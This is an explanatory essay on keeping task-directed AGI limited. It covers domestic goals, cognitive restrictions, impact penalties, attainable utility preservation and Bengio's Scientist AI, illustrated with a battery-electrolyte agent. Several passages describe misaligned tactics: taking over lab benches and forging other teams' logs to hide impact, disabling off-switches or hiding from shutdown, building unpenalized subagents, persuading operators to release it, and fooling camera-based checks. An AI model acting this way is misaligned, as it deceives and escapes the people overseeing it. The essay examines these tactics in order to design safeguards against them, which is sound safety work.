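# Keeping a task-directed AGI small: domestic goals and restricted cognition

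## What a limited task agent is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can take up most kinds of intellectual work, as a capable person can, without engineers rebuilding it for each new subject. People usually contrast it with chess programs. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that AI programs had beaten people in chess and many other single domains, yet nearly everyone in the field agreed that they still fell short of human ability in some critical way. A limited AGI is a general system whose makers limit its mental and material powers to what its work requires. The hope is that such a system could do something valuable without also being able, or inclined, to do something terrible.

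### Tasks and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI systems by how they take direction. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, pursuing aims that may be very long-range. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group on the book, pointed out that even an AI with an office job and no plans to take over the world would count as a sovereign. Genies and sovereigns differ in who decides what the system does next, but Bostrom thought the line between them was a fine one, since either could more or less do the other's work.

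Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the genie a "task AGI" in articles he wrote between roughly 2015 and 2017 for Arbital, an explanatory website he helped to found. *Task-directed AGI*, one of these articles, defines it as a general system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. "Make as many batteries as possible" is not such an order, because more effort always yields a better result.

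In an invented example that appears to qualify as a limited task, a battery company asks a task AGI to find an electrolyte (the medium that carries ions between the electrodes) for a sodium battery that lasts 1,000 charge cycles. The agent may use at most 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), 200 laboratory samples and 60 days. These terms, together with the list of machines and accounts open to the agent, make up the assignment's scope, which is the set of actions, targets and resources it authorizes.

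The job has a definite end, but the schedule is tight. Even if the winning cell goes on test on the first day, running a thousand cycles in 60 days leaves about 86 minutes for each charge-discharge cycle. The agent will have to cycle its cells fast or predict long life from short tests, and extra equipment would always help.

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Limited AGI* that limited abilities and resources may be enough for task AGIs because their activities are limited in scope, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. He adds that a task AGI would not limit itself automatically. Designers have to make it do so, which requires solving several safety problems first.

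He expects two further benefits. Users can answer the system's questions before and during the work, and it may be easier to describe one job done safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, than to describe everything people value. Overall, he thinks the approach only reduces the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also creates a moral hazard, because whoever gives the orders holds a tempting power for as long as the system runs.

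In the comments on the same Arbital page, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that this was a good trade. A genie needs a person to take part in every medium- or long-term decision, which he thought would rapidly become impractical. He preferred an agent that predicts what its user would say if asked. Such an agent would make mistakes about people, but he expected most of them to be harmless. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious genie could make a burrito without predicting what humanity would think of AI burrito-making in the long run, and that such a genie was plausibly a lot easier to build. They did not settle the disagreement. Christiano's objection is strongest if the world relies on such systems, and weaker for a single 60-day search with one customer.

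### The pink cars

Yudkowsky's test case, in Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and to do just that. Most of the difficulty is in the word "just". The agent must not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or paint everything in sight to be sure of covering anything that might be a car. It must not use cheap white paint under pink light. It must not build self-replicating machines that keep going after the last car is done, or build a second AI that does any of these things.

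A safe agent also has to interpret its goal as being about cars, not about the pixels from the webcam used to show it a pink one. It has to avoid running over bystanders, and it must not use poisonous paint even if it is cheaper. It needs an abort button that also stops any machines it has started.

The last requirement on the list defines a limited agent. The AI should not want to improve itself or control resources beyond what painting the cars requires. If the painting requires new technology or resources, the AI should ask its user first.

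A limited task agent must not want more resources than its task needs. An agent that wants more computers but cannot get them does not meet this requirement. The limit depends on the task and can be high, since painting every car on Earth would take an enormous amount of paint, labour and access to other people's property. Somebody therefore has to work out what each task needs.

### Limits on wanting and limits on thinking

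Bostrom uses the term "domesticity" for giving an AI goals of limited scope. In a passage quoted in Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), he says it seems extremely hard to specify how a superintelligence should behave in the world at large, because one would have to settle every trade-off in every situation. Specifying its behavior in a single situation might be manageable, so designers could motivate the system to act only on a small scale, "within a narrow context, and through a limited set of action ...".

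This is a limit on motivation, and it combines well with a physical one. As Grace summarizes in *Superintelligence 14*, the AI could be trapped and also have no wish to escape. Danaher cautions that the system's idea of a small footprint has to match ours, which is itself a serious engineering problem.

A cognitive restriction limits what a system can or will think about, rather than what it may do. Bostrom's nearest equivalent is stunting, a form of capability control in which designers reduce the system's intellectual faculties or the information it receives. Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 13* warns that a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information.

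Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*. Suppose an AI suddenly receives an Internet connection. If its designers have directed it successfully, it does good things online because it wants to and knows which things are good. If they have limited it, it does nothing with the connection, because nobody has approved the Internet as something for it to think about. If they have relied on opposition, they were counting on the AI staying offline.

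The same choice arises with an off-switch. Designers can try to build an agent that wants the switch to exist and to reflect its operators' decisions, and that has no wish to influence those decisions. This is a motivational limit, because the agent can consider the forbidden act but rejects it. Designers can instead try to build an agent that never thinks about the switch. This is an architectural limit, set in the machinery that determines which computations run.

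A system can have one kind of limit without the other. Suppose an electrolyte agent has read everything, including cryptography, employment law and the psychology of laboratory managers. It could work out how to talk the staff into a 201st sample, but its goal gives it no reason to. Its goal is domestic and its cognition is unrestricted, so its safety depends entirely on the goal being right.

An agent with restricted knowledge can still have an unlimited goal. Consider an agent whose models contain only electrochemistry and whose goal is to push battery cycle life as high as possible, forever. It cannot plot against the staff, because it has no concept of them, but it would still run cells until the sodium salts ran out and use all the computing time it could get.

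### Why an agent might work against its limits

Much of the worry about these limits comes from a standard idealization, the expected-utility maximizer. Such an agent gives every possible outcome $o$ a number $U(o)$, its utility. It estimates how probable each outcome is under each plan $\pi$, and picks the plan with the highest probability-weighted total:

$$\mathrm{EU}(\pi) = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

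Suppose the electrolyte agent's utility is 1 if it has found an electrolyte that qualifies and 0 if it has not. After one good test, the agent puts its probability of success at 0.97, since the test equipment might be faulty or a record corrupt. A repeat test raises the probability to 0.99, and a second instrument raises it to 0.995. Because no evidence justifies complete certainty, there can always be another check that raises expected utility slightly, and the utility function doesn't penalize checking. The agent may therefore never have a reason to stop, even though its goal seems to have a natural stopping point. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* makes this argument using the enchanted broomstick from Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, which pours water into a cauldron that already looks full.

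Another check takes instruments and computing time, as does almost anything else an agent might pursue. Instrumental convergence means that agents with very different goals tend to have the same reasons to gain resources, ability and security. For example, most goals give an agent a reason to stay in operation because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

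Arbital's page on limitation warns that designers of a limited AGI would presumably have to block such reasons "all over the place". In the electrolyte agent, the part that books laboratory time has a reason to seek more of it, and the part that speeds up simulations has a similar reason to seek more resources. An expected-utility maximizer tries to acquire things because its calculations favor doing so. It therefore has no separate "drive" or "emotion" to remove, although many people have suggested curbing an AI's ambition that way.

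A restriction is reflectively stable if the system would keep it when free to rewrite itself or build a successor. Goals are often reflectively stable. In the standard illustration, which appears in *preference stability*, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he currently objects to the murders that would follow. By the same logic, an AI that cares only about paperclips will avoid becoming one that doesn't, so a goal's stability is not evidence that it is good.

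Restraint is harder to preserve. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility clears a set threshold. It will approve of building another satisficer, but it may equally approve of building a maximizer, whose results would also clear the threshold but which would lack the satisficer's restraint.

A limit is also fragile if it exists only in the code and the agent's goal gives it no value. Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* describes an AI that is merely indifferent to a piece of safety code and so leaves it out of the next version. An architectural limit therefore needs some support from the agent's goals, unless its makers can prevent the agent from rewriting itself or building successors.

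### Not running the search

Yudkowsky responds to these pressures in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, where he sets the rule that an AGI should be designed so that it and its operators never come into conflict. He treats an agent as a collection of searches, such as a search through possible strategies for one that would do a given job.

Suppose the designers disconnect the agent from the Internet to keep it offline. If the agent still searches for a way to connect, their plan works only if the search fails. The search may cover strategies that nobody on the team imagined, so even if the designers had closed every route, they could hardly be confident of it. An AI might produce mobile-phone signals by modulating its memory accesses, or persuade an operator to let it out. Yudkowsky adds that neither of these would be the real surprise, since a human has already thought of them.

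In *Limited AGI*, last updated in February 2017, Yudkowsky concludes that designers of limited systems should follow the rule "don't run the search" rather than try to ensure that the search returns the correct answer. Where they have not finished aligning the system, it should not be computing at all. They should still disconnect the cable as a fallback, but having a fallback does not justify running the search, just as a nuclear plant's containment shell does not justify allowing a meltdown.

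A related rule limits how widely the agent searches. Yudkowsky argues in *Minimality principle* that the safest plan is the one that needs the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which may not be the plan with the fewest risky-looking physical steps. For most routine work, the agent would search for strategies within one domain. Searches across every domain would be rare, visible to the programmers, and subject to their permission, and operators would check the results before anything proceeded. The electrolyte agent searches within chemistry when it chooses the next mixture of solvents. If it looked for any possible way to get a passing result, its search would also cover the staff and the software that counts the samples.

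Yudkowsky himself describes building an agent that obeys these rules as a major open problem. Useful searches tend to include unwanted ones. For example, a good enough search for ways to fetch coffee will by default include ways to prevent a shutdown. Keeping the agent from thinking about shutdown is also awkward, because the best explanation of the world around it includes an off-switch.

### The limits on the electrolyte agent

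To keep the electrolyte agent small, a designer could apply five restrictions. Only the restriction on its goal has to work through the agent's preferences, while the others can be imposed at least partly through its machinery or its surroundings.

1. The goal is domestic. The agent wants one qualifying electrolyte, confirmed to a reasonable standard, and then wants to stop. An impact penalty subtracts value for changes it makes to the world beyond the task.
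2. Resource caps fix the computing at 10,000 GPU-hours, the samples at 200 and the time at 60 days, with similar ceilings on money, data and network access.
3. A domain restriction admits electrochemistry, the relevant materials science and the operation of the laboratory's equipment, and no other field.
4. An epistemic exclusion keeps the minds of the laboratory staff out of the agent's models, or allows only crude models of them. Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is a task AGI built around an exclusion of this sort.
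5. A ban on self-improvement holds the agent to the algorithms it started with. In Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* the corresponding type is the known-algorithm non-self-improving agent, or KANSI, whose makers understand all its component algorithms.

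## Deciding how much power the task needs

Each of the five restrictions takes something away from the electrolyte agent, so its designer first has to know what the agent doesn't need. That depends on the size of the search.

### What the search requires

Suppose the company's chemists will consider five sodium salts, 20 solvents mixed two at a time, 30 additives and three concentrations. Twenty solvents make 190 pairs, so there are 5 × 190 × 30 × 3 = 85,500 possible electrolytes. The laboratory can test 200 of them, or about one in 430. The agent has to choose those 200 largely by computation, and 10,000 GPU-hours would give each candidate about seven minutes of GPU time. That is too little for detailed quantum-chemical calculations on most of the list, though a trained model could give a rough estimate in far less time.

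| Ability | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Needed | The agent must know which salts and solvents react with sodium or break down at the cell's voltage, and work out why a cell failed. |
| Simulation | Needed | With one test for every 430 candidates, it has to rank mixtures before anyone makes them. |
| Laboratory planning | Needed | Long tests must start early, and the instruments hold a limited number of cells. |
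| Programming | Useful | New code speeds up the analysis of odd results. A fixed set of approved routines could do most of this work more slowly. |
| Persuasion | Unneeded | The assignment already grants the samples and machine time. Reporting results does not require changing anyone's mind. |
| Knowledge of its operators | Useful in crude form | The agent needs their working hours, who can approve a request and what they count as a pass. It doesn't need to know what worries them. |

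Programming is the hardest row in the table to decide. An agent that can write any program can also write another agent, which is a lot of power to grant for quicker data analysis. The designer may prefer the approved routines even if the company loses a week of its 60 days by using them. Persuasion is also harder to drop than it looks in the table, because a clear explanation with good reasons for giving one mixture the last sample is persuasive.

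The abilities in the table may not be separable. Yudkowsky points out on Arbital that a general system has no separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so nobody can set the two abilities at different levels. A language model that learned chemistry from papers and forums also learned something about how people argue. So a designer may know exactly how much power the task needs but be unable to build an agent with only that much.

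### Too weak to matter, or too strong to be safe

Yudkowsky thinks most restrictions on an AI either leave it too weak to be useful or fail to make it safe. If the company lets the agent choose only from a published catalogue of electrolytes, the agent is harmless but nearly worthless. Requiring only that it communicate in text leaves all its abilities intact, and the staff may carry out whatever it writes. In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that cannot model minds in detail as one of "fairly few open candidates" for a restriction that adds safety and still leaves the system able to do something game-changing. Such an AI could be extremely good with material objects and technology.

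He thinks the restriction would have substantial drawbacks. It would rule out several obvious ways of using the AI to make progress on AI or on working out what people value. Most of the other safety problems would remain.

Yudkowsky's standard for usefulness is very high. He uses "game-changing" to mean an achievement large enough to alter how the arrival of advanced AI turns out, and a better sodium battery would not do that. The battery company only needs the agent to beat a conventional search on cost or time, so an agent limited to the table could be well worth building for the company but useless for Yudkowsky's purpose.

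### Whether developers would accept the loss

Christiano objected, in the comments on the same page, that developers wouldn't accept a behaviorist genie. He wrote that it "would be shocking" if people took such a massive loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. He could imagine it only if all the reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed, and either the world had become very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group had taken it over. He also doubted that keeping an AI from thinking about people would make the safety problem much easier. The first objection applies to any limit that makes an AI much less effective and that competitors are free to ignore.

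In an exchange about genies on Arbital, Yudkowsky said he didn't expect a genie to be at a computational disadvantage to a sovereign. Christiano explained that the disadvantage he had in mind was the genie's constant need for human decisions. People would consult other AI systems to make those decisions, and those systems would need human decisions too. He thought the human effort might therefore increase exponentially, which would be much worse than a hundredfold increase.

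Companies have so far behaved much as Christiano expected. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* described OpenAI and Google in 2025 as investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees that could do practically any job. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, the computer scientist in the headline, opposes that course. But according to Fortune (2026), he said at Davos in 2025 that agents were where companies could "make the fast buck", and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible".

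One reply is that a narrow system can still be powerful. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which no biologist can do by inspection. Its developers trained it mainly on experimentally measured structures from the public Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, notes that AlphaFold used only a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. By his estimate for GPT-4, that is about $2 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations.

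AlphaFold had a large set of measured protein structures to learn from and a clear way to score its predictions. A battery company is unlikely to have anything comparable for sodium cells run to 1,000 cycles. A system like AlphaFold could handle the simulation work listed in the table, but somebody would still have to plan the tests and notice when an instrument had drifted. Aguirre himself cites self-driving cars as a warning, because driving is nominally a narrow task, but doing it reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world.

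### Rules that bind everyone

The other reply is to stop competitors from ignoring the limits. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a plan for this in his essay. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the most acute risks come from systems with high levels of all three. He calls the alternatives "Tool AI". Examples include a strong Go program, which is highly capable but narrow and easy to control, and a general, capable system that only answers questions and so lacks autonomy. Systems with two of the three properties are more useful and more dangerous than those with one, and he thinks they would take major effort to manage.

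The electrolyte agent is capable and works on its own for 60 days, so it stays out of Aguirre's danger zone only if its knowledge is actually narrow. If a company takes the cheaper route and gives the laboratory's accounts to a powerful general model, it combines capability, autonomy and generality in a system that only needs to find a battery ingredient.

Aguirre wants governments to make it expensive to build AI systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, meaning liability for harm even if no one proves fault, and everyone in the supply chain would share it. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or by giving sufficient guarantees of control. Aguirre would also cap the total computing behind any model's output at $10^{27}$ operations, more than any model had used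 when he wrote, and the speed of operation at $10^{20}$ operations per second. He thinks governments could enforce these caps through the supply of specialized chips, because very few companies make them.

This is close to the coordinated world that Christiano thought necessary, so it meets his objection only if governments can bring that world about. Aguirre's plan requires at least the United States and China to decide independently against building superintelligence, and then to agree on verification. The caps would also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier systems improved at that rate, after five years $10^{27}$ operations would achieve what takes nearly $10^{29}$ at the start.

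Aguirre also admits that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, and that an extremely capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. His suggestions include training systems with deliberately weakened planning ability, and combining limited components into a larger system that people can understand, an idea he takes partly from Eric Drexler. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost". Executives such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cite those cures as a reason to build AGI. Aguirre answers that humanity can wait and still get most of the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. This is a strong argument for people who expect to live that long, but it is weaker for those who are ill now.

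### A predictor without a goal

Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" could know about almost anything but would have no goal, whereas the agent described in the table has a goal but knows little beyond its work. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control. Their design aims to eliminate goal-directedness and restricts the system's actions to answering questions with probabilities.

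A chemist might ask whether a cell with a certain mixture will last 1,000 cycles, and the system might answer with a probability of 0.3. It would calculate this by averaging over competing theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. If two theories explain the evidence equally well and one predicts a fire, the answer has to reflect both. The paper argues that ordinary training methods often let a network settle on one explanation arbitrarily.

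*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep goals out of an AI predictor. If a journal article claims that an additive doubles a battery's cycle life, the training data records only that someone made the claim. The predictor has to weigh whether the claim is true as a separate hypothesis. This should train it to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens in the world after it answers, so it doesn't push the predictor towards answers that steer events.

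The paper then bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among the possible predictors at any one level of training error. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the share a thousandfold, the chance of training producing a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that the real numbers are small because serious harm would require many false safety judgments that all fit together, and nothing in the training favours such a pattern. It specifies what the data-rewriting step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

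A predictor could still contain a hidden goal-seeking process that gives sensible explanations while distorting the few answers that matter. The paper argues that such a process would either show up in the explanations or have to keep up a consistent pattern of errors, which training penalizes. It acknowledges that some of the network's beliefs may never be expressed in words. The paper's bound also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. For example, the theorem doesn't protect a laboratory if the predictor fails to foresee that a mixture gives off toxic gas because nobody has data on it.

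Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop this design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Even if that is true, Christiano's worry about effectiveness remains, because a perfectly accurate predictor that leaves every action to people can still lose business to an agent that acts. Bengio seems to want to close that gap. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview recorded in April 2026, writes that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents outside its argument, and LawZero describes them as current research.

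Wiblin also mentions critics who think the approach would be less technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late, because frontier systems advance so fast and cost so much to match. The fear about cost is reasonable. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* put LawZero's initial funding at $30 million. Bengio wants to use the Scientist AI to check what other companies' agents propose to do, and he says a checker must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He therefore hopes donors, governments or AI companies will pay to train one at frontier scale. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on domain-specific theories, using networks much smaller than frontier models. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* reports that Bengio has also called for companies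 and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems, which would at least give his project time.

The battery company has an easier problem, since a predictor of cycle life doesn't have to compete with frontier models. Two hundred samples in 60 days is three or four a day. A chemist could read the predictor's ranking each morning and approve the day's mixtures, so the process would need very little of the human attention that worried Christiano. An agent could also work at night and respond quickly when a cell fails on a Sunday.

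If the company wants that, the 2025 paper describes a middle option in which a Scientist AI checks the actions a narrow agent proposes. The agent is trained on limited data or distilled from a general model, and it can operate only its own apparatus. The paper also warns that people can accidentally turn a predictor into an agent. If a script repeatedly queries the predictor for what an agent would do next to reach 1,000 cycles, and carries out each answer, the company again has an agent with a goal.

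## Writing a goal that stays within the task

If the battery company wants an agent and not just a predictor, it has to give the agent a goal. The more domestic the goal, the less the other four restrictions have to prevent.

### The oracle in its box

*Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* quotes Bostrom's argument for domesticity, which was that a narrow situation involves fewer trade-offs than the world at large. An agent that works only with cells, solvents and test benches doesn't have to decide how much clean water to give up for a cheaper factory. Its designer could list most of what matters in the laboratory, such as not starting fires and not spoiling anyone else's samples.

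The classic example is an oracle whose final goal is to answer questions correctly, usually from inside a sealed environment. Suppose a chemist asks it whether a certain mixture will last 1,000 cycles. The goal calls for a correct answer but doesn't limit how the oracle gets it. Like the electrolyte agent, the oracle can always become slightly surer by running more simulations or having someone build more cells, so it could use vast resources to answer one question.

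A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* was surprised that Bostrom thought domesticity would be easier than directly specifying values. Earlier in the book, Bostrom had argued that even an AI with the goal of making exactly ten paperclips might cover the universe with computing infrastructure, because it could always use more computers to check its count. This is a good objection to relying on a finite target. But a domestic goal is also supposed to restrict the scale, the context and the kinds of action, so preventing this expansion depends mostly on those restrictions.

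Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) rejects the suggestion that an oracle needs no goal. It argues that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose which information to gather and which of all possible outputs to give as its answer. Someone who looks at her watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel that she is pursuing a goal, but she wanted to answer, and she had earlier chosen to buy the watch. Bengio tries to avoid this problem with a predictor that is never rewarded for what happens after it answers.

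Another suggestion is to give the oracle the goal of affecting the world only through its answers, with infinite negative utility for any other effect. Yudkowsky points out that no physical machine can meet this condition. A spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room, and chaotic processes can amplify tiny disturbances into large ones. Every plan then has an expected utility of minus infinity, even if the unavoidable chance of an infinite loss is only one in a trillion, so the agent has no basis for choosing between plans. A usable goal needs a finite penalty that grows with the size of the effect.

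### Putting a price on impact

Suppose the electrolyte agent has found a promising mixture and is choosing between two ways to confirm it. In plan A, it repeats the test on its own benches and reports the result. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.99 and has an impact of 1, in a unit chosen by the designer. In plan B, it takes over every test bench in the building, which ruins the other teams' experiments. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.999 and has an impact of 20.

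An agent that cares only about success picks plan B because its chance of success is 0.999 rather than 0.99. It would still pick plan B if the impact were 20 million. The task is finite and the agent has no interest in a second electrolyte, but it will disrupt the whole building to raise its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points.

The designer can subtract a penalty from the value of each plan:

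$$V = P - \lambda I$$

Here $P$ is the probability of success, $I$ is the impact, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is the price of one unit of impact. Plan A wins when

$$0.99 - \lambda > 0.999 - 20\lambda, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda > \frac{0.009}{19} \approx 0.00047.$$

With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.001$, for example, plan A is worth 0.989 and plan B is worth 0.979. If $\lambda$ exceeds 0.99, the agent prefers doing nothing, which is worth 0 because it has no chance of success and no impact. The agent correctly chooses plan A for any $\lambda$ between 0.00047 and 0.99.

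The lower limit of that range depends on which plans the agent can think of. Suppose it finds a plan that also succeeds with probability 0.999 but has an impact of only 2, because it delays one colleague's experiment. The penalty per unit of impact now has to be above 0.009 for the agent to prefer plan A. The designer has to set the penalty before knowing what plans the agent will find, and the right penalty depends on how much the colleague's experiment matters. This brings back some of the trade-offs that a domestic goal was supposed to avoid.

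A more serious problem is that the agent's penalty depends on measured impact. Suppose the designer measures impact from the building's records. In plan C, the agent takes over every bench, as in plan B, and then fills the other teams' logs with plausible readings. The measured impact falls to 0.5. Plan C is worth $0.999 - 0.5\lambda$, which beats plan A by

$$0.009 + 0.5\lambda.$$

This is positive at every price. Raising the price makes plan C look even better, because the agent gains more by hiding its effects.

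A commenter on Arbital passed on a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn about a robot that made a similar mistake without scheming. Her team had trained the robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to produce that result. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The commenter thought the team had fixed this by adding information about the positions of the robot's joints. Designers can fix a measurement this way once they notice the error, but plan C works by keeping people from noticing.

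### Attainable utility preservation

The calculation above takes the impact numbers as given. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a way to produce them without listing every possible harm, by measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Breaking a vase, for instance, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. If the designers wrote the agent's goal wrongly, an agent that has kept its options open is more likely to be able to pursue the right goal once they correct it.

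Their penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

Each $R_i$ is an auxiliary reward function, which means a rule that gives points for something other than the task. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total number of points the agent could expect under that rule if it took action $a$ now and then did as well as it could, with later points counting for less. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The formula therefore compares acting with waiting, for each of the $N$ auxiliary goals, and adds up the differences. The agent then maximizes

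$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task itself. In the experiments, Scale was the total of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, so the penalty didn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals and could earn 50 points on each after waiting. If it acts, it could earn 40 on one and 55 on the other. The penalty is 10 + 5 = 15, and the scale is 100. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, acting reduces the agent's reward by about 0.1.

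The gain of 5 points counts against the agent because the formula uses absolute differences. Turner and colleagues chose this partly because an agent that expects people to switch it off can improve its prospects on almost every goal by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't penalize hiding. Penalizing gains should also discourage an electrolyte agent from collecting spare computers, since they would make it better at almost anything.

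Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps. The possible side effects were getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, and stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone. The researchers gave 1 point for completing the task and subtracted 2 for the side effect, but hid this penalty from the agent. They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions.

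The full method achieved the best possible outcome in all five worlds. In the off-switch world, this meant letting the shutdown happen and failing the task. The researchers also tested versions with one or more features changed, along with an earlier penalty called relative reachability, which counts the situations an agent can no longer reach.

| Version | Main difference | Failed on |
|---|---|---|
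| Full method | Compares acting with waiting at each step, and looks several steps ahead | Nothing |
| Ordinary learner | Has no penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Starting state | Compares the world with how it was at the start | Off-switch, pallet |
| Inaction | Compares the world with one in which the agent never acted | Vase |
| Decrease only | Ignores gains in ability | Off-switch |
| Model-free | Learns by trial and compares only one step ahead | Off-switch |
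| Relative reachability | Ignores gains, and compares with a world in which the agent never acted | Off-switch, vase |

The vase failure comes from comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase would have fallen off the belt and broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the rescued vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward for the rescue and puts the vase back on the belt to break. The full method makes a new comparison at each step, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving the vase alone.

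The model-free version fails with the off-switch because it compares disabling the switch with waiting just one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step, and each later step counts for 0.996 of the one before. Staying on forever is worth $1/(1-0.996) = 250$. If the agent can still disable the switch on the next step, waiting now is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it immediately is therefore only 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it kept waiting. The full method avoids this by simulating what follows from each choice.

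The penalty weight $\lambda$ also had an upper limit in these experiments. Finishing the task ended the episode, after which the agent could get no reward on any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the whole scale, which left a reward of $1-\lambda$ after weighting. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished by reaching the goal.

These were very small worlds, and the full method had a perfect model of each one. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limitations of the original method: it requires computing the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to set $\lambda$, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They adapt the penalty to language-model agents by using scores from other models or simple checks, and raise $\lambda$ whenever they observe a failure.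 This wouldn't stop plan C, because its harm doesn't appear in the records.

### Ways around the penalty

Turner's vase and pallet are small examples of problems that Yudkowsky had listed on Arbital. An agent that tries to minimize change might freeze its surroundings. In the laboratory, it could lock the other teams' instruments so that their results stay as they are. The starting-state agent did much the same when it stopped the pallet. An agent that minimizes change might also alter people's minds so that they don't notice what it did.

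An agent might also cancel the effects its users wanted. A good sodium battery could change the electricity market, and the penalty might count that as an enormous impact. The agent could find the electrolyte, report it as required, and then make sure nobody manufactures it. To prevent this, the designer could exempt the wanted consequences from the penalty, but she would then have to specify them all, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

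The penalty may also fail to cover a subagent. Suppose the electrolyte agent writes a program with the same task and no penalty, and the program takes over the benches. If the designer counts only what the original agent does, the plan might have an impact of 1 and a 0.999 chance of success. It would then score higher than plan A at every penalty weight. A better measure would include everything the program does, but the agent would have to predict this accurately before starting the program.

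Replacing the maximizer with a satisficer doesn't solve the problem. If the agent accepts any plan with at least a 0.98 chance of success, its rule doesn't favor plan A over plan B or over the satisficer's old loophole of turning itself into a maximizer, because all three qualify.

Yudkowsky also worries that a low-impact agent would try as hard as possible to drive its impact towards zero, which could have strange results. He would like an agent that keeps its impact small, sees that this is going well enough, and stops, which he calls "mild optimization". The open problem is to define mild optimization so that the agent doesn't look for every loophole in the impact measure and doesn't approve of building a subagent that optimizes harder.

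He also suggests conservative planning, in which an agent prefers plans similar to ones people have already approved. An agent that has seen people cook burritos would make one by cooking, not with nanotechnology. In the laboratory, it would prepare and cycle cells the way the chemists do. This would rule out plan C without anyone having to measure its impact, because forging other teams' logs is not an approved procedure. A commenter objected that conservative agents would still be at a significant disadvantage to others. That may matter less in this search, where the agent needs a new mixture but can use familiar laboratory methods.

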